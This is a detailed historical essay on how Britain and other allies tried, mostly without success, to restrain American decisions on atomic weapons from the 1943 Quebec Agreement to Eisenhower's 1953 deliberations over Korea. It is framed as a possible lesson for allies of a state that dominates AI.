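# Allied pressure as a restraint on American nuclear use, and what it suggests about AI dominance

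## The American arsenal and the British veto, 1943–1950

Between 1950 and 1958 American leaders repeatedly considered using atomic weapons in Asia, first in the Korean War and later in crises over Taiwan and the small islands near the Chinese coast that its Nationalist government held. Allied governments often objected, with mixed results. American presidents made promises and took some back, and they overruled some allies outright, while other allies wanted the nuclear threat kept. The crises are therefore a test of whether weaker states can restrain a much stronger friend. The same question arises with artificial intelligence, because a state with a wide lead in the field might gain military or economic power that no other state could match, and its allies would want a say in how it used that power.

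Allied leverage is an ally's ability to change a stronger state's decision by withholding, or threatening to withhold, something the stronger state needs. An ally that only argues may have influence, but not leverage in this sense.

### The balance in June 1950

When the Korean War began in June 1950, the United States had nearly three hundred atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to deliver them to Soviet targets, according to Roger Dingman's *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (1988). The Soviet Union had exploded its first nuclear device only ten months earlier. It could deliver a weapon to the United States only by sending bombers on one-way missions or by smuggling it into an American harbour aboard a merchant ship.

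Despite its nuclear lead, the United States needed other countries' airfields until it had bombers and missiles that could reach the Soviet Union from home. According to Dingman, no aircraft fitted for nuclear weapons was outside the continental United States when the fighting started. Planners at Strategic Air Command, the air force's long-range bomber arm, thought they would need three months to bomb Moscow into submission because they lacked adequate forward bases and overseas fuel supplies.

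Those countries ran a risk that Americans for the moment did not. If an American president used the bomb and Moscow chose to retaliate, it could most easily strike Europeans. Soviet ground forces heavily outnumbered Western ones on the continent, and London lacked the distance that protected Chicago. Ken Young's *The American bomb in Britain* describes how the first American airfields in England lay exposed in East Anglia, close to the North Sea and outside the cover of British air defences, which faced south-east. The Labour government was so unconcerned about this that it licensed the export of advanced jet engines to the Soviet Union, which used them in a fighter and in the light bomber that soon became one of the main threats to those airfields. Later secret assessments concluded that few people in Britain would survive a full nuclear attack.

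### What allies could ask for, and what they could refuse

An ally that wants a say over another state's weapon can seek a right to consent, consultation or information, in descending order of strength. Consent means that the stronger state may not use the weapon without the ally's agreement, a right Britain held under a secret agreement of 1943. Consultation means that the stronger state must ask for the ally's view before deciding, but need not follow it. President Harry Truman offered this to the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, on 7 December 1950, when he told him that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain, according to Philip Jessup's *Memorandum for the Record* (1950). Information means that the stronger state must only tell the ally what is happening or what it has decided. The communiqué that Truman and Attlee issued the next day went no further than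 this, recording only Truman's wish to keep Attlee informed of developments that might change the situation.

An ally in the 1950s had four ways to refuse cooperation. It could withhold legal consent where a treaty or understanding required it, which was easy to do but worked only if the stronger state felt bound by the agreement. It could deny the use of its bases and territory, either by refusing to host aircraft or by forbidding a particular mission after they arrived. In a shared war, it could withhold troops and political support. Washington cared about such support in Korea because, by Dingman's account, it had gone to war there to defend collective security and its own leadership of the non-communist world. Finally, an ally could leave the alliance. This threat was awkward to make because the ally would also lose the alliance's protection, but it was plausible. Young reports doubts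 about whether Britain would accept the risk of annihilation or go back on the alliance when the moment came.

In the 1940s Britain also had uranium ore, and in the bargaining of 1947 the ore counted for more than the legal right.

### The Quebec Agreement and the consent of July 1945

British scientists and officials at first worked on the bomb more urgently than the Americans. Andrew Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, calls Britain the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb, in September 1941. The British believed they were ahead, so they showed no enthusiasm when President Franklin Roosevelt proposed a joint project. Within about a year the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project, while Britain could not find the steel or the skilled men for even a pilot plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned that the early British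 research was "a dwindling asset". The Americans had become reluctant to let British scientists into their project, and Winston Churchill went to Quebec in August 1943 as the weaker partner.

Churchill and Roosevelt promised in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) never to use the atomic bomb against each other, not to use it "against third parties without each other's consent", and not to give third parties information about it except by mutual consent. In return, Churchill disclaimed any interest in the post-war industrial and commercial uses of atomic energy beyond what the American president considered fair and just. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would supervise the work and settle disputes over the agreement's text.

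The veto applied to both countries, but in practice it bound only the United States, the only one about to have a bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill set no expiry date and no penalty for ignoring it. They also left it unclear whether the veto would outlast the war, because the preamble justified the arrangement by "common safety in the present War". In September 1944 they tried to settle part of this question with a note, signed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, that promised full collaboration after the defeat of Japan until both sides agreed to end it. Roosevelt told no member of his government about the note, and after his death American officials had to ask the British for a photocopy.

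The Americans applied the consent clause once. On 30 April 1945 Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, who represented Britain's military on the committee, told London that Washington would soon need to know British views on using the bomb. Churchill and Anderson discussed the form of the reply. Churchill initialled his approval on 1 July, and Wilson delivered it at the Pentagon on 4 July. Britain's consent takes up two short paragraphs in the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945). Jacques Hymans observes in *Britain and Hiroshima* (2009) that the consent was blanket, covering Hiroshima, Nagasaki and any further Japanese targets the Americans might choose.

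Historians disagree about why Britain consented. John Ehrman and Margaret Gowing, who wrote the British official histories, held that ministers knew they were too weak to do more than approve what Washington wanted, and hoped that agreeing readily would help extend atomic cooperation into peacetime. Others, including Barton Bernstein, argue that Churchill wanted the bomb as a postwar counterweight to the Soviet Union and so had his own reasons to agree.

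Hymans thinks both accounts wrongly treat Britain's leaders as if they all thought alike. He finds unease among the few men Churchill had let into the secret. Anderson expressed deep concern. Lord Halifax, the ambassador in Washington, suggested to the American Secretary of War, on his own initiative, that the Japanese be given 48 hours' warning. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's science adviser, assumed that the Americans would make some diplomatic proposal before using the weapon, but they did not. Churchill refused to inform the full cabinet or the chiefs of staff. When Anderson pleaded for more people to be told, Churchill wrote in the margin, "What can they do about it?" Attlee, who replaced him in the middle of the Potsdam conference that July, knew "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

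On any of these readings, no real disagreement tested the clause. The Americans did ask for consent, which they would not do in some later crises, but the only man who could have refused did not want to. The episode therefore doesn't show whether Truman would have accepted a British refusal.

### How Britain lost the veto

The clause did not last long after the war. In November 1945 Attlee went to Washington hoping to replace the Quebec Agreement with one that provided for consultation before use, a weaker right than the one he already held. Truman's advisers opposed the terms and, according to Brown, Truman soon dropped them. The two governments and Canada did sign a statement that they wanted "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy, but Attlee and Truman then disagreed about what it meant. Attlee thought it entitled Britain to the engineering knowledge it needed for its own plants,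 while Truman replied that it covered only basic science. R. Gordon Arneson, the State Department's atomic energy adviser, describes the dispute in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* and adds that the Americans also worried that Britain was too exposed in a future war to be a sensible site for plutonium reactors. In August 1946 the Atomic Energy Act settled most of the argument by making it a crime, punishable by death, to pass on restricted atomic data.

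The supply of uranium reopened the question of the British veto. Since July 1946 the United States and Britain had split new uranium ore equally, most importantly the ore from the Belgian Congo. Britain could not yet use its half, so it accumulated about 3,200 tons while the American programme ran short.

In 1947 members of Congress learned of the ore split and the consent clause. Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, who sat on the Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy, raised the matter that November with Robert Lovett, the Under Secretary of State, and James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense. Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that the senators understood the clause to require Canadian as well as British consent, although the text required only the two signatories to obtain each other's consent. Lovett explained that Britain had wanted the clause partly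 because it feared it would suffer the reprisals if the United States used the bomb in a European war. He then listed his aims, beginning with "scrapping" the agreement on that point.

Forrestal recorded the senators' demands more fully than their reasons. Brown gives two likely reasons. A foreign veto fitted badly with the new policy of firmness towards Moscow, especially for those who saw the bomb as the ultimate guarantee of American security, and the senators resented giving up half the Congo's uranium. Congress was about to debate the Marshall Plan, the programme of American aid for European recovery, and Vandenberg used this as leverage. He said he would feel obliged to propose conditions on aid to Britain if Lovett did not get what he had described.

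American officials put this to the British more politely. On 6 December Lovett cabled the Secretary of State, George Marshall, in London and asked him to tell the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, that congressional concern over uranium had brought the talks forward (*The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London*, 1947). Four days later Lovett repeated the point in front of the British ambassador, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947). He said he wanted to keep the matter out of the debate on European aid, and he proposed to get the wartime agreements "out of the way" and record the result in nothing more formal than an agreed minute.

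The British delegation arrived with cabinet instructions not to give up any of the stockpile. Its members flew home to consult halfway through the talks and came back ready to agree. The result, dated 7 January 1948, was a modus vivendi, a working arrangement that needed no vote in the Senate. Two weeks later Lovett explained it to the Joint Committee in remarks printed as *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* (1948). The arrangement dropped the consent clause and gave the United States all Congo production for two years, 250 tons already on their way to Britain, and most of the British stockpile.

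In return, Britain got an exchange of technical information in nine agreed areas, by Arneson's count. It also kept enough ore for its current projects and a share in the joint search for more, and the Combined Policy Committee continued. Because the new arrangement superseded the Quebec Agreement, Churchill's disclaimer of commercial interest presumably lapsed too. Lovett told the committee that had demanded the result that the information exchange seemed "heavily loaded in our favor". He had every reason to make it sound good, but Arneson, writing later for colleagues, agreed that the United States had shared less than Britain wanted. In February 1950 the British authorities exposed Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist in their own programme, as a Soviet spy, and the prospect of closer cooperation disappeared.

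Lovett attributed the British change of mind to frank talk about the needs of American bomb production and did not mention aid. That is hard to accept as the whole explanation, given what Vandenberg had said in November and how carefully Lovett had passed on the timetable. But British ministers also had their own priorities. In January 1947 they had secretly decided to build a British bomb, with Bevin arguing that the country could not accept an American monopoly. Ore was what the Americans needed from Britain, and ministers appear to have traded it for knowledge they could use in their own weapon. A say over the American bomb was a lower priority, if it was one at all.

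Hardly anyone outside the two governments knew enough to object. Even Lovett, in his statement, said the old clause appeared to bind the United States "to consult" Britain, when the word in the text was "consent". In October 1949 a member of Parliament asked what agreements existed on the atom bomb, and a minister replied that "formal agreements" did not regulate the cooperation (Hansard, 1949), which was accurate by then. The British government published the Quebec text only in 1954, according to the UK Parliament's treaty record for the *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943).

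### American bombers arrive

In the summer of 1946, while the diplomats argued over the clause, the American air chief, General Carl Spaatz, and his British counterpart, Sir Arthur Tedder, agreed between themselves that American aircraft could launch an atomic strike on the Soviet Union from airfields in England. They had worked together on the Normandy landings two years earlier and trusted each other. Young stresses that such informality was unusual, since the United States negotiated its base rights elsewhere quite differently. Construction began at once, and the secret installations for handling atomic bombs were ready within two years. Neither man secured, or apparently sought, a written rule about who would decide on a strike.

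The bombers came in force during the Berlin crisis of 1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded the western sectors of the city. Young counts three groups of B-29s sent to East Anglia, while Dingman writes of two squadrons sent to Western Europe. They agree that the deployment was a bluff, since the aircraft resembled those that had bombed Japan but had not been fitted to carry atomic weapons. Dingman finds that American officials doubted at the time that the deployment had done much to settle the crisis, and only later came to believe that it had. The timing was unfortunate for Britain, which had given up a veto over the bomb in January and by the summer was hosting the aircraft most likely to make it a target.

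Young argues that London did not insist on terms because the Americans knew what they wanted and the British did not, so British officials responded to each request as it came, "sometimes in apparent absence of mind". Their restraint was also partly deliberate. By early 1950 they worried that Washington might attack the Soviet Union from English airfields without regard to their views. They still agreed to further bases because they wanted to tie the United States more closely to the defence of Western Europe, and demanding a veto might have put that at risk. Some American officials suspected that in a crisis the British would try to stop atomic missions regardless of any written agreement. Having the bases on its soil gave Britain a possible means of restraining the bombers, which the Quebec clause no longer provided, but nobody knew how effective it would be.

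Soon after the fighting began in Korea, Strategic Air Command sent England aircraft that could actually carry atomic weapons, along with thirty Nagasaki-type bombs, complete except for their fissile cores. The cores stayed in the United States, ready to be flown over if the president gave the order. No written agreement obliged him to ask the British first, and the two governments did not agree on any wording about the use of the bases until the negotiations of 1951–52.

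## Attlee's flight to Washington and the British airbases, 1950–1952

In late November 1950 the United Nations army in Korea, under American command, held most of the North and expected to finish the war. On 27 November Chinese forces attacked it in much greater numbers. Three days later Truman (1950), in *The President's News Conference*, read reporters a prepared statement that Chinese leaders had sent in their troops despite long efforts to assure them that nobody had designs on their country. The damage came from his answers to questions, in which he said that he would take whatever steps were necessary and, as Dingman recounts, that the use of atomic weapons had always been under active consideration. He also suggested that the general on the spot would control the weapons. That general was Douglas MacArthur, who in July had told a visiting chief of staff that he saw "a unique use for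 the atomic bomb" in cutting off any Chinese army that entered the war.

The White House issued a correction about two hours later, according to The Charlotte News. A spokesman explained that only the president could order an atomic attack, a New Zealand newspaper reported (*Truman's Statement Clarified*, Papers Past). But people in Europe were at least as worried about whether he would order one as about who had the authority. In Washington, Senator Owen Brewster of Maine was already urging the use of the bomb against troop concentrations.

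The news reached London on the second day of a foreign affairs debate in the House of Commons, and by that night Attlee had proposed to fly to Washington. The next day the Home Secretary, Chuter Ede, could tell members only what he had heard on the eleven o'clock radio news, that Truman was pleased at the suggestion (Hansard (1950)).

The American magazine TIME reported that press, public and politicians across Europe suddenly feared a third world war. Nearly all British leaders, whatever their party, worried that the United States would get bogged down in a war with China and be unable to defend Europe. The French prime minister, René Pleven, and his foreign minister, Robert Schuman, pressed the same view on Attlee before he left for Washington. Few of these men claimed a right to control the bomb. Churchill, then leader of the Opposition, thought that when an ally bears almost the whole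 weight "it is natural that he will have the control".

### Six meetings in five days

American officials expected Attlee to ask for consultation before any use of the bomb, and probably for consent. In a position paper filed with Jessup's memorandum, they advised Truman to make no commitment "restricting the action of the U.S." and instead to stress his desire not to use the bomb, his sense of responsibility for it, and his expectation of moving in step with the British. Truman apparently went over this material beforehand with his Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, according to Jones's *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation over Use of the Atomic Bomb* (2011).

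The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the American armed services, were ready to be more definite. According to Dingman, they recommended telling Attlee that the United States had "no intention" of using atomic weapons in Korea unless they were needed to protect an evacuation or prevent a major military disaster. Both were real possibilities, because the army was in retreat.

The first meeting, on Monday 4 December, dealt with China. Truman's account of it is in *Frank Exchanges In Talks With Attlee*, part of the 1956 newspaper serialisation of his memoirs, held by Papers Past. Attlee had kept in close touch with the Asian members of the Commonwealth, and he wanted to know what Peking would demand in return for a ceasefire. Acheson, who was not optimistic about negotiating, expected Peking to ask for diplomatic recognition, a seat on the United Nations Security Council and concessions on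 Formosa (Taiwan). Truman admitted that all his military advisers thought the line in Korea could not hold, but he still wanted to try.

The British ambassador, Sir Oliver Franks, continued the argument afterwards in Acheson's office, as Jessup (1950) recorded in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*. Acheson said that the United States needed a single foreign policy for both sides of the world. If it surrendered in the Far East, especially because of something its allies had done, Americans would turn against helping those allies in Europe. The United States therefore had leverage over Britain too, since Attlee wanted American strength in Europe above all, and Acheson was warning Franks that British pressure over Korea could put it at risk.

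Acheson also said he wanted to avoid putting an army on the Chinese mainland, and to avoid all-out bombing of China, which could bring in the Soviet air force. So the Americans had already ruled out much of what the Europeans feared. The British then spoke of the importance of Asian opinion, and Jessup noted that they meant India's. Acheson did not think the Indians could be relied on.

On Tuesday the two leaders met on the presidential yacht. Truman said the United States would fight to the finish, and Attlee replied, "We are in it with you." Attlee then argued for treating China more gently. He thought the Chinese Communists might break with Moscow, as Tito's Yugoslavia had in 1948, and that treating them as satellites would only drive them closer to the Russians. Acheson answered that the American people could hardly accept aggression in Asia and resist it in Europe. General George Marshall,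 now Secretary of Defense, argued that the United States could not afford to let a hostile Formosa split its chain of island outposts. The British then suggested leaving Formosa to Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader, while recognising that Peking governed the mainland. Marshall said the biggest problem with Chiang was that nobody could replace him.

Truman's cabinet met at five that afternoon. His adviser Averell Harriman suggested conceding a little on critical materials, so that Attlee would "have something to take home to justify his trip", according to notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Tuesday, December 5, 1950* (1950). Rearmament had made raw materials scarce, and the British feared that the United States was taking too large a share.

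Wednesday's two meetings covered economic problems, Western Europe and defence, but not Korea, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The British argued that American troops in Europe, even half-trained ones, would do more than anything else to stimulate European efforts. Shortly before the morning session, Lovett telephoned from the Pentagon to say that radar stations in the far north had picked up large formations of unidentified aircraft. Fighters took off, but about an hour later, when Truman was in the meeting, Lovett reported that a disturbance in the Arctic atmosphere had caused the false readings.

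The same day, Attlee told about 700 people at the National Press Club that wherever the American flag flew in Korea, the British flag would fly beside it (TIME's *National Affairs Agreeing to Disagree*).

The leaders returned to the Far East on Thursday. Attlee wanted Peking to take China's seat at the United Nations, and Truman refused. Attlee also distrusted the American idea of a "limited war", in which the United States would blockade Chinese ports or bomb supply centres in Manchuria without invading. He thought people would soon clamour for total victory. Acheson conceded that the United States could do little to China short of all-out war. The two sides agreed not to leave Korea voluntarily, but the Washington correspondent of *The Times* reported that they had not settled what to do if the Chinese drove them out (Papers Past's *Voluntary Withdrawal Out of Question*).

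Attlee did best on subjects where the Americans already agreed with him. In the communiqué of 8 December, reproduced by the Truman Library (1950), the two governments called for the early appointment of a supreme commander for the new integrated force in Europe. They promised to work for an equitable distribution of raw materials and left the details for later. They recorded that they differed on China's seat at the United Nations.

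That week Britain could have threatened to withhold its troops in Korea, its vote at the United Nations, or the airfields where American bombers were stationed. Nobody appears to have mentioned the airfields, and Attlee promised twice, once in public, that the troops would stay. He had influence in Washington as a close ally, but he did not try to use any of these as leverage.

### A promise made on Thursday and replaced on Friday

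On Thursday Attlee seemed to get a stronger assurance about the bomb than the position paper allowed. Truman told that day's meeting that he and Attlee had just been discussing the bomb, that the two governments had always been partners in the matter, and that he would not consider using it without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing. Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good it "wasn't made any better by writing it down", and Attlee thanked him.

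Jessup wrote this down the same day, in a single copy for Acheson's office, and noted that the official account of the meetings left it out. According to the University of Toronto Libraries' *Truman-Attlee Discussions*, Attlee had asked for Canada to be consulted as well, and Truman had agreed.

As Friday's final meeting began, Acheson sent for Arneson, his atomic energy adviser, to help with the communiqué. Shortly after noon Truman left the meeting and went to his office with Acheson, Arneson, Lovett, Harriman and the Treasury Secretary, John Snyder. Lovett reminded the others how strongly members of Congress had objected to Britain's wartime right of consent. While they talked, Arneson drafted two sentences saying that Truman hoped world conditions would never call for the use of the atomic bomb, and that he wanted to keep Attlee informed of developments that might change the situation.

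Truman approved the wording and asked Acheson to get British acceptance, which Franks gave. Truman then read the sentences to the full meeting as something he and the prime minister had settled between them. The new wording replaced consultation with only a "desire" to keep the British informed. The meeting ended at twenty past one, so the British had little more than an hour to consider the change.

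This is Arneson's version. Acheson's memoirs credit Franks with the drafting, and a biographer of Franks repeats that story, but Arneson contested it in a later oral history. If Arneson wrote the sentences, the Americans drafted the weaker wording and the British accepted it. If Franks did, a British ambassador helped remove the promise to his own government from the text, presumably because he judged that Truman could not publish anything stronger. Arneson was in the room and his account is more detailed, but he wrote it later. Jones dates the memorandum to January 1951, while its file number and a State Department editor's note point to January 1953, just before Truman left office.

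Soon afterwards the two governments compared their minutes. Wayne Jackson, an American official, found that the British record of Thursday's meeting included Truman's promise. The Americans asked the British to remove it, arguing that Truman had corrected himself on Friday and that his correction changed the record of the conference. The British deleted the passage from the copy they exchanged with Washington but refused to remove it from the copies in their own files.

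Both governments therefore held a document that supported their own position. Arneson later told F. W. Marten of the British Embassy that the American position was the text of the communiqué, "no more and no less". British ministers could still believe that they had Truman's word, but a successor would have little reason to feel bound by it. Truman had made the promise personally and refused to sign it, and his officials denied that it stood.

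Attlee flew home via Ottawa and reported to the Cabinet on 12 December. Jones finds that the Cabinet Secretary's notebooks convey Attlee's feelings better than the official minutes do. That afternoon Attlee told the Commons that he was "completely satisfied" with what Truman had told him about the bomb and that there was no difference of opinion between them (Hansard (1950)). Churchill asked for a clearer definition of the position. A Labour member, Frederick Elwyn Jones, asked whether the Americans now accepted that they must consult Britain and get its approval before using the bomb in any action involving British or other United Nations forces. Attlee preferred to say nothing more.

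He had reason to stay silent, since Washington might have contradicted him if he had claimed a right of consultation, and disclaiming one would have publicly given up a claim his officials were keeping on file. But his silence also left Parliament unable to hold either government to the promise.

### How close the United States came to using the bomb

Dingman concludes that Truman and his senior advisers never seriously considered using nuclear weapons in the weeks around Attlee's visit to Washington, and most of his reasons have nothing to do with the visit. Attlee's supporters could point out that the world feared atomic war when he went and that none followed, but Dingman's account gives little reason to credit the visit.

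Some of the reasons for American restraint were military. Once large Chinese forces had entered Korea, the Pentagon's planners saw only a defensive use for the bomb there. The Joint Chiefs were unsure whether the situation was desperate enough for that, and they sent the army's chief of staff, General J. Lawton Collins, to see for himself. MacArthur told him that the ground situation was stabilising and advised putting off any nuclear decision. Collins then said publicly that he saw no need for atomic bombs in Korea. Even General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, opposed using them there, though he thought his bombers might have to leave for the Pacific at a moment's notice.

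Truman had political reasons as well. His remarks had looked careless, and he could best show leadership by staying composed and keeping control of the weapon. Notes made during the talks show that he meant to resist pressure from "the Limeys" for a share in that control. On this evidence, the visit may have made him more protective of his freedom to decide.

Allied opinion already counted in Washington before Attlee left London. In mid-November second-level officials at the State Department had considered using atomic weapons in Korea and rejected the idea. They expected it to shatter unity in the United Nations, lose the United States respect in Asia and perhaps bring war with China, and they judged that this harm far outweighed any military gain. In January 1951 Stuart Symington, who chaired the National Security Resources Board, told the National Security Council (NSC) that the bomb was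 America's "political ace". Acheson called it a political liability and said that threatening to use it would "frighten our allies to death" without worrying the Soviets. Allies can restrain officials who fear their reaction, even without making a demand. How much that fear restrained American officials here is hard to measure, because the military arguments also weighed against using the bomb.

The visit did have one smaller effect. TIME reported that Truman deliberately made no major policy statement while Attlee was in Washington, to avoid drawing attention to their differences.

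### Bombs on Guam, April 1951

The promise was first tested four months later, in early April 1951, when American officials believed that the Chinese were preparing a large offensive and that the Soviet Union had moved three divisions into Manchuria. On 6 April Truman told Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that he had decided to send bombers and complete nuclear weapons across the Pacific. Dean arranged to transfer nine bombs to the air force. The United States had sent bombs without fissile cores to England and Guam the previous summer, but it had not sent complete weapons abroad since 1945.

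Truman assured Dean that he was not giving the air force permission to drop the bombs. He also promised to consult the NSC's special committee on atomic energy before giving such permission, but the committee consisted of two of his own cabinet secretaries and Dean.

American officials did ask the British that day to agree to the bombing of targets beyond Korea if aircraft from outside the peninsula made a major attack on United Nations forces. The British questioned the American estimate of the danger, and Acheson did not press them. Other governments with troops in Korea also had reservations. Dingman's account follows the deployment almost hour by hour, and nothing in it suggests that anyone told an ally about the nine bombs. But the eighteen members of the Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy knew about them by 10 April.

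Within weeks of moving the bombs, Washington gave General Matthew Ridgway, who had succeeded MacArthur, qualified authority to launch atomic strikes in reply to a major air attack from outside Korea. Strategic Air Command sent a team to Tokyo to plan the strikes. These steps weakened the possible defence that Truman's oral promise did not apply because moving a bomb is not using it. A president who gives a field commander conditional authority to use the bomb has surely begun to consider its use. Even under the communiqué's narrower wording, it is hard to think of a clearer example of a development that might change the situation.

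In March 1951, alarm in London about MacArthur grew. One British diplomatic report called him "the mad satrap" who would drag Britain into full-scale war, and the Cabinet decided to press for tighter orders to him. Truman wanted to dismiss him for his own reasons, but the Joint Chiefs were at first reluctant. Dingman argues that sending atomic bombs to the Pacific helped win them over, because it showed that Truman objected to MacArthur's public statements and not to his strategy, and because it gave them a reason to want a commander they could trust completely. If Dingman is right, the British got the dismissal of a general they feared partly through a nuclear deployment that Truman apparently hadn't told them about.

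The bombers and their weapons returned to the United States in late June 1951, and Truman did not send nuclear-armed aircraft abroad again. Dingman attributes this to the administration's own reluctance. As far as his account shows, the allies had not known enough to object.

### "Joint decision"

Britain was in a stronger position where the Americans needed its territory, as the arrival of American bombers in July 1950 had already shown. When the American air force asked to send them, the Royal Air Force refused to agree without a political decision, because Moscow might regard the move as unfriendly. The American ambassador had to call Attlee out of a Cabinet meeting to ask him. Attlee suspected that Washington wanted a show of strength aimed at Moscow, which he thought would be wrong. After considerable debate, his ministers approved the deployment on condition that the two governments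 made it look routine. Less than three weeks later, Truman sent ten similar aircraft to Guam without needing another government's approval, because Guam was American territory.

In 1951 the British tried to turn this practical advantage into an agreement. Jones's notes cite the files that record the effort. The British Chiefs of Staff considered atomic warfare in January, and Attlee held two staff conferences on it at Downing Street in March. American and British officials discussed the use of atomic weapons on 6 August and again on 11 September. On 13 September, H. Freeman Matthews of the State Department sent Acheson a summary of a discussion with Franks and Air Chief Marshal Sir William Elliot. The Americans present were Matthews, Paul Nitze, who headed the department's Policy Planning Staff, and General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

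Successive British governments wanted a formal agreement that the Americans would consult them before using the bomb anywhere, but the Americans were determined to keep that decision to themselves. Jones adds that British caution frustrated the Americans, but they recognised an overriding need for allied support in a general war. That need gave Britain some power to restrain them, chiefly in a war with the Soviet Union, where the English airfields mattered most.

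Attlee's strongest argument for a British right to be consulted was the precedent of the Quebec Agreement, but the agreement was still secret, and his government was helping Washington keep it that way. In December 1950, while Attlee was in Washington, the member of Parliament Raymond Blackburn cited it in the Commons and demanded an assurance that Britain would be consulted (Hansard (1950)). Churchill, who had signed the agreement, wrote to Attlee in February 1951. British and American officials conferred closely on how Attlee should reply, and Jones thinks it likely that Churchill left the agreement out of his war memoirs as a result.

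Franks was still writing to London about the talks on 18 and 20 October, days before the general election that returned Churchill to power. Churchill went to Washington in January 1952, and the bomb was again one of several subjects on the agenda. The State Department's *Records of the Meetings and Supplementary Documents* include a meeting at the Treasury attended by an official responsible for international materials. The communiqué from the visit said that the use of the bases in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision" in the light of the circumstances at the time, and this wording governed the bases from then on. Duke's *United States Defence Bases in the United Kingdom* traces the phrase to Attlee's and Churchill's dealings with Truman.

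Read naturally, the phrase gave Britain a right of consent over the airfields, since two governments cannot decide something jointly if one of them refuses. This was more than Truman had offered Attlee in 1950, and both governments had now published it. But they did not define an emergency, say who would take the decision for each side, or set a procedure for a crisis in which the bombers might have only hours. Because the phrase referred to circumstances, either government could also argue that there was no time to ask. Duke finds that people have read the words differently at different times. He calls the arrangement a "gentleman's agreement" and notes that Britain alone among the countries hosting American bases was apparently content with one.

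The two leaders also limited the joint decision to what American aircraft did from British soil, rather than extending it to all use of the bomb. Churchill could refuse to let a bomber leave Suffolk for Moscow, but the phrase gave him no say over one that left Guam for Manchuria.

Truman had good reasons to accept a rule of this kind and no other. Any host government has a claim to control what foreign forces do from its territory, and Britain could back that claim by closing the airfields. A general right over the weapon would have revived the veto that Congress had insisted on ending in 1948, and Arneson's account of the drafting in December 1950 shows that Truman's advisers remembered that quarrel well. The United States also had less need for allied permission in the Pacific. It owned Guam and was occupying Okinawa, the April task force's original destination, and it was modifying aircraft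 carriers to take nuclear weapons.

In Asia, Washington wanted political support from its allies. As the Korean truce talks made progress, it asked them to join the Greater Sanctions Statement, which threatened war beyond Korea if the other side broke an armistice. Acheson suggested to Anthony Eden, Churchill's foreign secretary, that fear of a wider war had led Moscow to call for talks. The allies could bargain over the statement because it needed their signatures, but signing it gave them no say in which weapons the Americans would use to carry out the threat.

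In early February 1952 the British Chiefs of Staff and their representatives in Washington tried several times to get further information from the Americans, efforts that Jones calls fruitless. In March 1953 Eden had to ask the new Eisenhower administration about consultation over the bomb as well as about the bases.

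## Eisenhower's council weighs atomic war in Korea, 1953

When Eden asked about consultation in March 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower had already told his advisers not to discuss weapons with the allies. Eisenhower had taken office in January and inherited a stalemated war and a nearly complete armistice agreement. According to the National Security Council's *Analysis of Possible Courses of Action in Korea* (1953), negotiators had drafted some 63 articles and disagreed on one major point, the return of prisoners. The United Nations side would send home only those who wanted to go, while the Communists wanted all prisoners back. Eisenhower also inherited a rule that American forces in Korea could use atomic weapons only to escape a military disaster, and only with the president's approval. Over the next four months, he repeatedly asked whether to use them earlier and in less serious circumstances.

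The main evidence is the council's secret minutes. S. Everett Gleason, the council's deputy executive secretary, wrote these summaries one to eight days after each meeting. They show fairly well what each man argued, but they make it hard to judge how seriously he meant passing remarks, including several by Eisenhower.

### The Kaesong proposal

On 11 February the National Security Council (1953) discussed Kaesong, an area of about 28 square miles that the arrangements for the armistice talks protected from attack. General Bradley, still chairman of the Joint Chiefs, reported that the United Nations commander, General Mark Clark, believed the Communists were filling it with troops and supplies for an offensive. Clark wanted permission to strike first, but the Joint Chiefs opposed giving it. John Foster Dulles, the new Secretary of State, thought the immunity should end, but said he would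 need time to prepare America's friends.

Eisenhower asked Dulles to seek allied agreement to ending the Kaesong sanctuary. He then suggested using tactical (battlefield) atomic weapons on Kaesong, saying it was a good target for them. Bradley thought it unwise to mention this to the allies yet. Dulles complained that the Soviet Union had managed to set atomic weapons apart from all others, and he wanted to break down what he called a false distinction. Eisenhower said that if the allies objected to the bomb, the United States might ask them to supply the "three or more divisions" needed to drive the Communists back without it. But he ended by ruling out any discussion with the allies of military plans or weapons.

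Eisenhower was proposing to demand extra troops from allies who objected, rather than facing a threat from them to withhold troops. They had few to offer. According to the National Security Council, countries other than the United States and South Korea supplied about 7 per cent of the ground and naval forces and less than 2 per cent of the air forces in November 1951. Eisenhower can hardly have expected three more divisions, and the remark sounds more like irritation than a plan. His ruling also meant that nobody would put the choice to the allies. Dulles could ask them whether to end the immunity of Kaesong, but he could not tell them which weapon the president had in mind for it.

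### Eden's request for a private promise

In June 1952 Churchill heard a rumour that the Americans might use nuclear weapons against dams on the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China. According to the National Security Archive (2005), a research institute in Washington, he wrote urgently to Truman that this would be "out of all proportion to Korean events". The Americans had no such plan, but Churchill lacked any arrangement for finding that out.

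Eden met Dulles in Washington on 5 March 1953. Dulles argued for creating a threat of pressure on mainland China to discourage it from sending more forces to Korea or Indochina. When Eden questioned him, Dulles replied that the government had not yet decided on specific measures, according to the State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to the President*. The reply was true, but it did not reveal that three weeks earlier Eisenhower had suggested using the bomb at Kaesong.

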